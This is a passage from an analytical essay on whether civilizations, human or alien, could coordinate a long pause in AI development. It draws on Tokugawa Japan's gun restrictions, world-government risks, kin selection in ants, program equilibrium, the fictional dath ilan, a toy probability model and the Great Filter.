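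The Japanese largely gave up shooting one another. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords rarely fired on protesting peasants, partly because they feared losing their legitimacy. Peasants who took guns to a protest fired them only as signals. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one took a gun away from a man it considered selfish. According to Enomoto, people also had less need for weapons once they could rely on their lords for protection.

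This is an impressive record of restraint in using a technology, but such restraint would not be enough for AI if building a capable system were itself dangerous. Unlike a farmer's gun, a misaligned AI might act without anyone deciding to use it.

More relevantly, Japanese guns largely stopped improving. Matchlocks remained the main type for more than three centuries, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan* by Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), while Europeans moved on to flintlocks and then modern rifles. Historians disagree about whether the shogunate intended this. lupusyonderboy quotes Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, who think guns lost their importance because the wars ended, and Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate deliberately stopped production and innovation to keep guns from rival lords.

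If Lorge and Totman are right, this was not really restraint, because few people wanted better guns. Even so, their explanation suggests that one government might find a pause easier, since a world without enemies has less military use for AI. But people would still want AI that cures diseases or does their work. Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026) quotes a theory that peace encourages investment and prosperity helps keep the peace, because people who expect good returns from their farms or businesses have more to lose from violence. Tokugawa Japan is one of the theory's main examples.

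### Why Japan's isolation ended

In July 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, to demand that Japan open to trade. His steamships could move against the wind without sails. Perry demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted him to stop firing, and said he would come back with more ships. Fifteen years later the shogunate had fallen, and Japan's new leaders began learning everything they could from the West.

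Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the Baruch Plan study, uses Japan's case to explain why societies find it so hard to refuse useful technologies. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he says that a group can ignore a new technology for a long time, but if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must eventually adopt it or lose its resources. Technology opens the door, he says, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He says Japan could make its own choice only until the West decided to interfere. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, adds that the sea gave Japan much more freedom than it would have had on the Asian steppe.

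Dafoe repeats the story that Japan forgot how to make guns, which the historians' evidence contradicts. His argument doesn't depend on it, because Perry's advantage was his steamships and modern cannon. Outside pressure also worked through divisions inside Tokugawa Japan, which was much less unified than a singleton would be. The shogun ruled over more than 200 lords who had their own armies, and two of their domains, Satsuma and Choshu, acquired Western weapons and led the overthrow of the shogunate.

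A government that ruled a whole planet would never face a foreign fleet like Perry's, so it could fall centuries behind what was possible without a rival taking advantage. Bostrom notes that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were close enough to threaten it, but few species are likely to have such neighbours before they can build AI. Japan kept its limits on guns for nearly 250 years even though other countries were advancing. If a pause needs only 30 or even 100 years, a planet without outsiders might manage it.

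A pause's hazard rate also rises with the number of independent powers. If each of six powers has a 1% chance per year of breaking the pause, and their decisions are independent, the pause has about a 16% chance of lasting 30 years. If there is only one government, with the same 1% chance per year of breaking it, the pause has about a 74% chance of lasting that long.

### How one government could fail

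That comparison assumes a single government would be as reliable as each of the six rivals. A single government might be less reliable, for several reasons.

A world government's mistakes could go uncorrected. Bostrom points out that when one state adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. A bad world government would have no neighbours to do this. Diamond gives the example of the Cultural Revolution, when a few leaders shut down the education system of the world's most populous country, which nobody could have done to the whole of Europe. Rival states can also expose a lie. American officials doubted the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths, but if a world government concealed an AI accident, there would be no foreign intelligence services to contradict it.

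This is a better argument against world government in general than against its ability to pause AI. If one country closes its schools, others can limit the damage by keeping theirs open, but they cannot limit the damage from an AI that threatens everybody. Disaster may follow if any one power in a divided world wrongly decides that its AI is safe. Under a world government, only that government could make the mistake, though nobody could overrule it.

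The economist Robin Hanson thinks giving one government that much power is dangerous in itself. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, a 2018 blog post, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. Even if the risk is only one in a thousand each month, the person has about a 37% chance of surviving 83 years, or roughly a thousand months. Hanson thinks real people are safer because their minds are divided and the suicidal part rarely wins. He fears that a world government would make it easier for a whole civilization to act on a passing mood.

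Hanson also worries that a world government would decay. Large organisations tend to become rigid as they age, and at present younger rivals can replace them. He has warned that a central authority might prevent anyone from settling other stars because it could not control the settlers once they left. Hanson thinks such a government would be dangerous largely because it could stop a technology everywhere. But in his own 1998 model, which Bostrom cites, competing colonists burn up the resources of space in a race that a singleton could prevent.

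A government without foreign enemies may still want AI to protect itself from its own people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and informers can change sides, but a ruler might hope that machines would do neither. Bostrom's surveillance system depends on AI to interpret what billions of cameras record. A world government might therefore need fairly capable AI to enforce a ban on more capable AI, and its officials would be tempted to keep improving the AI they had. They would be most tempted, and least patient about safety, when they feared losing power.

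Factions within a unified civilization could also race each other to develop AI. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, the lord of Sendai, a wealthy domain in northern Japan, secretly sent craftspeople to learn gunmaking and then built a hidden gun works. It operated until the nineteenth century. Although the gun works was only a small threat to the shogunate, a secret AI project in one province or ministry could threaten a whole planet.

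Finally, the government might collapse. The Tang, Ming and Qing dynasties in China and the Tokugawa shogunate in Japan each lasted between 265 and 290 years. If a world government had a constant chance of collapse each year and lasted 270 years on average, it would have an 89% chance of surviving a 30-year pause and a 69% chance of surviving a 100-year one. But those are some of the longest-lasting governments in history. The Qin dynasty, which first unified China, fell after 15 years, and the Sui, which reunified it eight centuries later, lasted 37. If the average were 50 years, the chances would fall to 55% and 14%. A collapse during a pause could also be worse than never having united, because the frightened leaders of several new states would inherit the chips and the knowledge.

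### Does unity come before AI?

This matters only for species that unite in time to slow AI development. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. A disaster might speed this up, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But a singleton created by AI would come too late to organise a pause.

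The political scientist Alexander Wendt went further in a 2003 article called *Why a World State Is Inevitable*. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and argues that two forces push towards it. People and groups struggle for recognition as equals, and competition between states makes weapons and wars increasingly destructive. In his account, states first form a society with shared rules, then a wider world society, then a system of collective security in which states defend one another. Wendt thinks each of these arrangements is unstable because some people still lack secure recognition, which only a world state can provide. He guessed that one would appear within 100 to 200 years.

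Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that Wendt's argument leaves too little room for human choice, since leaders and peoples can refuse to give up their independence. Nuclear weapons might also keep separate states stable by making it too dangerous to attack them. Wendt's mechanism might not work on a planet whose inhabitants care less about recognition. If destructive weapons drive a species to unite, AI may be the weapon that frightens it enough to do so, and by then the AI race would already have started.

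The anthropologist Robert Carneiro reached a similar conclusion by counting independent political units. He estimated that the world had about 600,000 of them some three thousand years ago, mostly villages, and fewer than 200 by the 1970s. In 1978 he extended the trend and projected a single world state by about 2300. Another anthropologist, Raoul Naroll, had earlier projected one by around 2200.

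These dates depend heavily on how one extends the curve. If the number of units kept falling at the average percentage rate that took it from 600,000 to 200 over 3,000 years, it would reach one in roughly another 2,000 years. A date as early as 2300 requires the decline to speed up, but since 1945 the trend has reversed. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, mainly because empires broke up. Carneiro also believed that states had grown by force rather than by voluntary agreement. If he was right, nuclear weapons have made the usual way of unifying states much more dangerous.

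Even if Wendt and Carneiro are right that humanity will eventually unite under one government, it has not done so before developing AI. Telegraph cables first made it possible to send orders across an ocean in minutes in 1866, and within about 160 years people were building AI that they feared losing control of, which left little time to unite the planet. A species that took a thousand years to get from the telegraph to such AI would have a better chance of uniting first. So would one whose people all lived on a single open plain, if Diamond is right that geography helped to unite China and divide Europe. Hive-like species might unite more easily for biological reasons.

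### Who reaches AI at all?

If unity slows invention, some unified species may never learn to build AI, and this report would not count them as civilizations. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 species with cities and writing unite early, and that 20% of these eventually become able to build AI, compared with 80% of the divided ones. That makes 60 unified civilizations and 560 divided ones. Unified civilizations are then just under 10% of the total, and this share, rather than the original 30%, should be used in estimating how many civilizations pause.

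A delay would matter much less, because stars like the Sun last for about ten billion years, and a species that reaches AI ten thousand years later than its neighbours still belongs in the count. But few governments are likely to hold a planet together for ten thousand years. A species might instead alternate between unity and division, as China did. If it spends half its time divided but advances three times as fast then, there is a 75% chance that it will be split among rival governments when it first becomes able to build AI.

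The count may also leave out the species best at restraint. A world government that saw the danger early enough might ban fast computers, so its people would never have the industry to build AI.

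## Would a different biology or social life make restraint easier?

A species might find it easier to slow its AI development because of what its members are like, whatever its government. They might all be close relatives, live for a thousand years or be unable to hide their intentions. No one has studied a technological species like this, but some animals on Earth have some of these traits.

### Close relatives

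An animal's relatives carry many of the same genes, so natural selection can favour helping them even at a cost to oneself. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton expressed this as a rule. A gene for helping spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Clones share all their genes, so their relatedness is 1. Sibly and Curnow (2017), in *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold*, give the standard values for siblings.

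| Relationship | *r* | Extra offspring needed for each one given up |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | 1 | More than 1 |
| Ant sisters with the same father | 3/4 | More than 1⅓ |
| Full siblings in most animals | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| Half siblings | 1/4 | More than 4 |

Ant sisters are unusually closely related because male ants hatch from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes. A father passes that whole set to every daughter, so full sisters share all the genes they inherit from him and, on average, half of those they inherit from their mother. But a female's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, so if a colony raises equal numbers of males and females, her siblings are on average no more closely related to her than her own offspring would be. Many biologists concluded that this form of inheritance could not explain why ants evolved workers that help instead of breeding. Rautiala,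 Helanterä and Puurtinen (2019) partly revive that explanation in *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis*. They calculate that in a stable population a female ant has to raise only 1⅓ sisters to make up for not breeding, compared with two siblings in animals with ordinary inheritance.

Field studies have found that the rule holds in other animals too. Some male turkeys help a relative attract mates instead of breeding themselves. In figures that Sibly and Curnow reproduce, the relative gains 6.78 offspring for each one the helper gives up, and their relatedness is 0.42. Helping therefore passes on about 2.8 times as many copies of the helper's genes as breeding would.

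To see how kinship could affect an AI race, suppose each of the two powers in the earlier example values the other's payoff *r* times as much as its own. If AI is perfectly safe and the rival pauses, pausing is worth 6 + 6*r* and racing is worth 10 + *r*, so pausing is better when *r* is above 0.8. The threshold is the same if the rival races. Clones would therefore pause, but ant sisters, just below the threshold, would race. If racing carries a 20% chance of disaster, a mutual pause is stable when *r* is above about 0.38, so full siblings could sustain one.

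However, the powers in an AI race would be whole colonies or nations, and members of different colonies or nations may be no more closely related than strangers. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection does not favour helping strangers, and it can favour harming them if the harm benefits the actor's own relatives. Human rulers have also fought close relatives. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though King George V and the German emperor were first cousins.

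Close kinship within garden ant colonies does little to keep peace between them. *The Evolution of Invasiveness in Garden Ants* compares populations of two related species. In the population with the most closely related nestmates (average relatedness 0.56), neighbouring colonies were small and attacked each other. In the most peaceful population, nestmates were about as unrelated as strangers (0.02), and workers from different nests did not fight.

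### The largest ant societies

That peaceful population is a supercolony, a society of many nests that can keep growing as long as it has room. The best-studied examples belong to the Argentine ant. In Argentina its colonies are usually tens or hundreds of metres across, but people have accidentally carried it around the world. *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant* (Moffett, 2012) describes one supercolony that covers 6,000 km of southern Europe and 1,000 km of California, where it may contain a trillion ants. A worker moved from one end of the supercolony to the other, or between continents, can join the local ants after a brief inspection.

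This is cooperation on a scale that only humans can match, among animals that are barely related. d'Ettorre (2022), in *The evolutionary puzzle of supercolonies*, suggests that it might persist because supercolonies begin as families, and their members remain more closely related to one another than to members of rival supercolonies. But *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* warns that supercolonies could be an evolutionary dead end, because selfish behaviour should spread when workers no longer help their own kin.

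The peace within an Argentine ant supercolony also ends at its border. *When supercolonies collide* (Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues, 2006) studied 16 places in California where supercolonies met, with weekly visits to nine of them for six months, and found sharp boundaries and consistent, intense fighting. *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin* (Seethaler, 2006) reports that the battles around one of the smaller supercolonies killed at least 15 million workers in those six months. Workers that have fought outsiders are more aggressive the next time, as *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* notes.

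Moffett argues that Argentine ants did not have to evolve a new kind of tolerance to form supercolonies. Any colony could grow that large without well-matched competitors, and colonies stay small where such competitors exist, as in the southeastern United States. If he is right, a supercolony's size shows how far it spread before it met an equal, but is little evidence of whether it could make peace with one.

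An intelligent species descended from such animals might resemble planet A if one colony covered the planet. If six colonies divided it, the species might do worse than planet B, because each colony's members would be completely loyal to it and deeply hostile to outsiders. This is speculation, and intelligent colonies might learn to negotiate in ways that ants cannot. Humans have ties that cross borders, whereas an adult Argentine ant that walks into another colony's territory usually dies. People emigrate and marry into other groups, and *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* points out that in-laws may share a genetic interest in the next generation even when they are unrelated.

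### Long lives and patience

A pause means giving up benefits now for safety that may arrive decades later. In the earlier example of a single government, building AI immediately was worth 7 on average and waiting thirty years was worth 9. A ruler who cares only about what happens in their own lifetime would value waiting less, because they might die before the thirty years are up. If the ruler has a 2% chance of dying each year, they have a 55% chance of living to see the result. Waiting is then worth only 4.9 to them, leaving aside the value of the years spent waiting, so they will build now. If the chance of dying is 0.1% a year, waiting is worth 8.7. The ruler should wait if the chance is below about 0.8% a year, which corresponds to an average of about 120 more years of life.

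Some evidence from animals links longer lives with more patience. In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Stevens compared how long 13 primate species would wait for a larger amount of food. Species that were bigger and longer-lived, with larger brains and home ranges, tended to wait longer. Because these traits occur together, the study doesn't isolate the effect of lifespan, and a short wait for food is very different from a thirty-year pause.

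If individuals lived much longer, officials who had seen the first AI accidents could also still be in office, and remember them, eighty years into a pause. A species whose members already lived for a thousand years would have less need of AI to cure ageing. But a leader who wanted to end the pause could stay in office just as long. Patience makes it easier for rivals who meet repeatedly to cooperate, but it also raises the stakes of a race with a permanent winner, because the losers could expect to spend another thousand years under a rival's rule.

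Short-lived people can take a long view too. Many care what happens to their children, and they can build institutions that outlive them. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund for future generations, and its governments aim to spend only about 3% of the fund each year. The rule works because it has wide support and a government that broke it would have to defend its decision in public. A treaty can protect a pause in AI development in a similar way.

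Institutions can also shorten people's time horizons. An American president may have thirty years left to live but only two before the next congressional elections, and a company's managers may worry about next quarter's results. Restraint depends on how far ahead decision-makers have reason to look, and lifespan is probably a poor guide to that.

### Minds that others can read

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, neither player knows how the other will decide. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a version in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's text before acting. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise.

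Suppose both powers in the earlier example submit this program, and AI is perfectly safe. The programs match, so both powers pause and get 6. If one power submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so its rival races and it gets at most 5. Neither can gain by switching, even though they play only once and nobody can punish a cheat afterwards, because each program checks the other's text before it acts.

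Tennenholtz proved a more general result for any number of players. Some set of programs makes an outcome an equilibrium if that outcome gives each player at least as much as it could still get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The six powers on planet B could therefore keep a pause if each could read the other five.

But the result also covers bad outcomes, such as two programs that always race. Another equilibrium has one power always pausing and the other racing 10% of the time, so the first averages 5.5 and the second 6.4. Being able to read each other makes a full pause possible, but the powers still have to settle on it.

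Tennenholtz's program is also brittle, since one extra space in the other program's text would make it defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate without being identical. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise does whatever its opponent would do against it. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. After about 20 steps on average, one of the simulations cooperates by chance, and every program back up the chain copies it, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects can exploit this one only 5% of the time.

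To make restraint easier, an animal's honesty would have to reveal its plans, including how they depend on other people's. A rival needs to know something like "she will keep her laboratories closed if we close ours, and reopen them if we don't". Blushing would not be enough, because it shows how someone feels and not what they will do. A species whose skin displayed such plans in patterns that everyone could read would meet this requirement.

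The patterns would have to be hard to fake. Ants use a simple biological version of Tennenholtz's program, in which they accept anyone whose smell matches their own colony's and attack anyone else. But the smell shows only which colony an animal belongs to, and some animals copy it. Caterpillars of the large blue butterfly smell enough like certain ants' young that the ants carry them into the nest, where the caterpillars eat the ants' young. If lying with its skin gave a mutant an advantage, honesty might not last long enough for the species to build computers.

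The plans would also have to stay the same after others had read them. Tennenholtz's players cannot change their programs after submitting them, but a leader who sincerely intends to pause may change her mind within days, or lose office, so her rivals would need to keep checking. She might also not know about a secret project in her own country, so inspectors would need to read the minds of the people who could be running it.

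That would still be much better than human verification. An inspector could ask every chip engineer whether they knew of a hidden data centre and believe the answer. But the inspector might also learn where the country's missiles were, a trade-off Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. And if a government wanted to race, honesty would reveal this sooner but wouldn't prevent it.

### The fictional world of dath ilan

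Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of Barasz's co-authors, has imagined a planet called dath ilan that succeeds in restraining its AI development. He has written about it in blog posts and stories, and *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects some of them. Dath ilan has a single civilization and a respected group called the Keepers, who handle dangerous ideas.

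In one story, the highest Keeper secretly tells the planet's nine legislators that the universe is more dangerous than they had hoped. They then call a closed meeting of 324 representatives. The plan is to slow or halt several major technologies and to allow far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered before. About a fifth of the world's smart people will appear to retire or burn out while secretly working on a new project. The representatives do not hear the full reasons, because explaining them would add to the risk.

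In Yudkowsky's fictional world of dath ilan, most people never learn why computers stopped improving. Schools teach ideas that would help with AI safety as part of other subjects, and nobody discusses advanced AI in public. When the Keepers bet against a project in a prediction market, it usually doesn't go ahead. Yudkowsky has confirmed that he thinks dath ilan would solve AI alignment in 97% of worlds.

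The story shows which conditions he thinks a long pause needs. The government has no foreign rivals. Experts notice the danger while computers are still weak, and the public trusts them without hearing their reasons. The Keepers deserve that trust, although one character admits that corrupt Keepers could steer the whole civilization without anyone noticing. Many people also keep a secret. If each of the 333 politicians had even a 1% chance of ever revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody did would be under 4%. To raise that chance to 97%, each would have to be about 99.99% reliable, and the members of the secret project would have to keep quiet as well.

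A story cannot show that real people could meet these conditions, or that such a society could arise and last. Dath ilan succeeds because Yudkowsky decided it would, and the 97% is his opinion about people he invented. It is still a useful thought experiment because dath ilan's people differ from us mainly in education and institutions. They are neither clones nor mind readers, so if Yudkowsky is right about what a pause needs, a species could manage one without exotic biology.

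### Which species build technology?

The traits above matter only if species with them learn to build AI. There are reasons to think that most species that build AI are more like humans.

No individual could invent a computer alone. People build on what earlier generations learned, a process called cumulative culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates it with the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian outback in 1861. Local Aboriginal people could live on the same land because they had inherited the knowledge of how to find and prepare its food. An octopus is good at solving problems, but it usually lives only a year or two, and its mother dies at about the time it hatches, so it has to start from nothing.

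On Earth, advanced technology has come only from a social animal, but to say this must be true everywhere is an extrapolation. A creature that lived for a million years might learn enough on its own to build computers. If it were the only such creature on its planet, it would also have no rival to race in developing AI.

Large nations need more than sociality, and Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argues in *Ultrasociety* (2015) that war produced them. Paying taxes, obeying laws and fighting for strangers can put an individual at a disadvantage within a group. But groups with these habits tend to defeat groups without them, so the habits spread. The logic resembles Hamilton's, since biologists can describe kin selection as competition between families (see *Extraordinary siblings*). Turchin applies the same logic to culture, which people can pass on to non-relatives.

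In 2013, Turchin and three colleagues tested the idea with a simulation of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In the simulation, military technology based on horses spread from the steppe, making war more intense, and cooperative habits spread through conquest. It accounted for about 65% of the variation in where large states appeared. That is impressive for a simple model, but other causes may have produced the same pattern. In 2022, Turchin and others used data on hundreds of past societies and found that both farming and military technology mattered.

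If Turchin is right that competition between groups made humans cooperative, and the same process works elsewhere, AI pauses will be harder to coordinate. The species that reach AI will be very good at cooperating, but mostly within groups that grew by defeating other groups. By then they may be divided into a few large, well-armed powers, like Argentine ant supercolonies that have run out of empty land. But the same process also reduces the number of powers, and might occasionally leave only one.

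In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues more broadly that natural selection shapes complex life everywhere, and that animals facing the same problems often evolve similar solutions. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved powered flight separately, and sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors. Aliens would also have to find food, escape danger and deal with one another, so he expects many of them to move, communicate and live in groups in ways we would recognise.

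Biologists have good evidence that traits like flight evolved several times on Earth. The evidence is weaker for the traits that matter here, because only one species has developed advanced technology. All the examples also come from one planet, whose animals share an ancestor and much of their genetic machinery. Even if most aliens that build advanced technology live in groups, we still wouldn't know how patient they are or how much they hate their rivals.

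*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, by Maxime Riché, takes the argument further by suggesting that the people who shape a spacefaring civilization are the winners of a series of races. Some kinds of chemistry produce life sooner than others, and some planets suit life better. One species then comes to dominate its planet, and within that species, particular regions, countries, companies and individuals get ahead. Each race removes some of the variety, so the winners on different planets may have more in common than their species do.

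Riché offers this as speculation and makes only the case for similarity. If it is right, it suggests that the people who decide whether to pause will often be those who got ahead by moving fast. Selection could also favor cooperation, since Riché thinks war and environmental damage might destroy some of the less cooperative civilizations first. For example, if half of all civilizations are cooperative and half of the others destroy themselves before they can build AI, two-thirds of those that remain will be cooperative. Riché expects such disasters to have much less effect than the races.

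Riché also gives more weight to civilizations that will control more of the universe, which makes sense for predicting how they will use it. But a count of how many civilizations pause weights them all equally, so it should include the slow and unusual ones that Riché mostly ignores.

Riché quotes the researcher Brian Tomasik, who expects many social animals to have norms of fair play but notes that a species could also limit infighting through authoritarian rule or strong loyalty to one's own group. Authoritarian rule might make a pause in AI development easier if it covered the whole planet. Group loyalty could make a pause harder if it didn't extend to the whole planet.

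If these arguments are broadly right, most species that build AI are social, learn from one another and belong to groups that compete. Species with clones, thousand-year lives or readable minds would then be rare, and human history would be better evidence about other civilizations than it first appears. But human biology has not determined how humans live, so a species just like ours could end up on either planet A or planet B. The people who kept the peace in Tokugawa Japan for more than two centuries had much the same bodies and brains as those who fought the civil wars before it.

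## Can the share of civilizations that slow down be estimated?

Multiplying a few probabilities gives an estimate and shows which assumptions it depends on. But none of the probabilities comes from a measurement, because nobody has watched a civilization go through its AI transition.

### Multiplying the chances

The estimate needs four numbers for each type of civilization, unified and rivalrous:

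- *w*, the share of all civilizations that are of this type
- *a*, the chance that such a civilization sees the danger and wants to slow down in time
- *c*, the chance that every capable actor then complies
- exp(−*λT*), the chance that the pause lasts *T* years if its hazard rate is *λ*

Multiplying the four numbers for each type and adding the two results gives the share of all civilizations that succeed:

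share = Σ *w* × *a* × *c* × exp(−*λT*).

Suppose that 20% of civilizations are unified and 80% are rivalrous, and that half of each type see the danger and want to slow down. Among those that want to slow down, every capable actor complies in 60% of the unified civilizations and 15% of the rivalrous ones. The hazard is 0.5% a year in unified civilizations and 3% a year in rivalrous ones. The table applies these assumptions, step by step, to 10,000 imaginary civilizations.

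| | Unified | Rivalrous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilizations | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| See the danger and want to slow down | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Every capable actor complies | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Pause lasts 10 years | 571 | 444 | 1,015 |
| Pause lasts 50 years | 467 | 134 | 601 |
| Pause lasts 100 years | 364 | 30 | 394 |

With these numbers, about 10% of civilizations maintain a pause for 10 years and about 6% for 50 years. Both types start the same number of pauses, because rivalrous civilizations are four times as common but only a quarter as likely to comply. But after 50 years, more than three quarters of the pauses still in force are in unified civilizations.

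All of these inputs are inventions, so the 6% is an example of the method and should not be quoted as a finding.

### Which guesses matter most

The next table shows the share of civilizations whose pause lasts long enough when one input changes at a time and the others keep their original values. The starting point is 6%, which assumes that the pause must last 50 years.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Share | Optimistic value | Share |
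|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing the danger and wanting to slow down | 10% | 1.2% | 90% | 10.8% |
| Unified share of civilizations | 5% | 2.8% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Compliance in unified civilizations | 30% | 3.7% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Compliance in rivalrous civilizations | 1% | 4.8% | 50% | 9.1% |
| Yearly hazard in unified civilizations | 3% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 7.0% |
| Yearly hazard in rivalrous civilizations | 10% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 9.3% |
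| Years needed | 100 | 3.9% | 10 | 10.2% |

The chance of seeing the danger and wanting to slow down makes the largest proportional difference, a factor of nine. It applies to both types of civilization, so if it is close to zero, the total is too. Inputs that apply to only one type have less effect because some civilizations of the other type still succeed.

The unified share comes next, with a factor of about four and a half. If that share were about 10%, as in the earlier example where unity slows invention, the total would be 3.8%.

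Among rivals, better compliance and a lower hazard raise the total much more together than separately. Raising compliance to 50% adds about 3 percentage points, and so does cutting the hazard to 0.5%. Doing both adds 14 points, bringing the total to 20%. Better compliance alone adds little because even an agreement that everyone signs is of little use for a 50-year problem if it usually breaks down within 30 years.

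All the calculations so far assume a constant hazard. If the hazard starts at the same values but doubles every ten years, as it might if AI became steadily easier to build, only 0.6% of civilizations keep a pause going for 50 years. This change lowers the total more than any single row of the table does.

About one civilization in 13,000 succeeds if all the inputs take their pessimistic values, and 62% succeed if they all take their optimistic values. Almost any answer between these extremes is defensible because nobody has the data to rule it out.

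### Why the evidence is so thin

Humanity is a single case whose outcome is still unknown, and it is divided among rivals, so it provides no direct evidence about the unified civilizations that account for most of the successes in the example. Chinese dynasties and Tokugawa Japan are the nearest substitutes, but none of them ruled a whole planet or had to restrain AI.

The inputs also depend on one another. Suppose half of all rivalrous civilizations are cautious. Each cautious civilization has a 90% chance of wanting to slow down and, if it does, a 28% chance of getting everyone to comply. For the other half, the chances are 10% and 2%. The averages are still 50% and 15%, but 12.7% of rivalrous civilizations start a pause, not the 7.5% you get by multiplying the averages. This is because most civilizations that want to slow down are cautious ones, which are also more likely to get everyone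 to comply. The right figure for compliance is the rate among civilizations that want to slow down, which here is about 25%.

Differences in the hazard have a similar effect. If half of all pauses have a hazard of 1% a year and half have 5%, 34% of pauses last at least 50 years, compared with 22% if they all had the average hazard of 3%. Other connections could lower the total. If the most dangerous AI is also the most powerful, the species with the best reason to slow down may also have the most to gain from cheating.

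We can't estimate the share of civilizations that slow down from the fact that humanity is on the verge of powerful AI and still alive. Every civilization that builds AI passes through this stage, so we would find ourselves here whether 1% or 99% of civilizations went on to slow down.

Some philosophers think we can infer more than that from our position. Under the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence, we should favour theories on which more observers are in our situation. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, apply this rule to *q*, the share of civilizations at humanity's stage that later spread across the universe. If few spread, more empty space is left for young civilizations like ours to appear in. Under the rule, we therefore divide the probability of each possible value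 of *q* by *q*, then rescale so the probabilities add up to one. Someone who thought 1% and 50% were equally likely would become 98% sure that *q* is 1%.

If a civilization has to clear several independent hurdles before it can spread, the rule makes each of them look harder. Slowing AI might not be one of those hurdles, because an escaped AI that spread across the universe would also fill the space where young civilizations could appear. For this argument, that would count as a civilization spreading successfully.

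Slow expansion also leaves more empty space, so under the rule, someone undecided between top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light should be 99.9% sure of the lower one. Engineers could test this strange implication. Olson and Ord say that if very fast spacecraft prove practical, the pessimism about survival would lose its support as well.

### What would one more case teach us?

Humanity's own result, when it comes, will be the first data point. How much anyone should learn from it depends on what they believed beforehand. To apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, a person multiplies the probability they gave each possible success rate by that rate after a success, or by one minus that rate after a failure, and then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. The table applies this rule to three people.

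| What the person believes now | Estimate now | After a human success | After a human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| The rate is probably 1%, but there is a 10% chance that it is 51% | 6% | 44% | 3.6% |
| The rate is close to 6%, as if 6 of 100 known civilizations had succeeded | 6% | 6.9% | 5.9% |

The second and third people give the same estimate today, but a human success would persuade the second that slowing down is fairly common and would hardly change the third's estimate. The third person's confidence is hard to justify, since nobody has seen 100 civilizations. A failure would teach both of them little, because they already expected one.

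A human success would mainly be evidence about rivalrous civilizations, and it would take a long time to confirm. If a pause began in 2030, nobody could know before 2080 whether it had lasted 50 years. Humans could not use a failure to revise the estimate if it killed everyone.

People could learn something sooner by looking at each step separately. If the United States and China agreed to stop developing AI and the agreement collapsed after 12 years, it would fail the 50-year standard. But it would still show that two rivals that distrust each other can both want a pause and comply with one, which would be good evidence for raising two of the inputs.

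### Is the sky silent because of AI?

Astronomers have searched for about 60 years for radio transmissions, laser pulses, giant structures and waste heat from distant technology, and have found none. One explanation is a "great filter", an obstacle that stops nearly all matter from becoming a civilization that spreads through space. The obstacle could lie in humanity's past, if life rarely begins, or in its future, if civilizations rarely last.

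Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI is the filter. He argues that AI improves much faster than space travel, so a civilization will build superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can end it. Settlements on several planets could survive one another's mistakes and learn from them, but would take many decades or even centuries to establish.

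Garrett estimates that a civilization sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years before this happens. He puts this lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation, which calculates the number of civilizations in our galaxy that are sending signals now. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the chances that a star has suitable planets and that life, intelligence and technology arise on them, and then by *L*. With optimistic values, a new civilization appears about once a century, so the number sending signals at any time is

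*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*,

or one or two. Astronomers could easily miss so few. In a popular article, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* (2024), Garrett suggests that the lifetime may be even shorter than 100 years, counting from about 1960, when humans could first exchange signals between stars, to the arrival of superintelligence around 2040.

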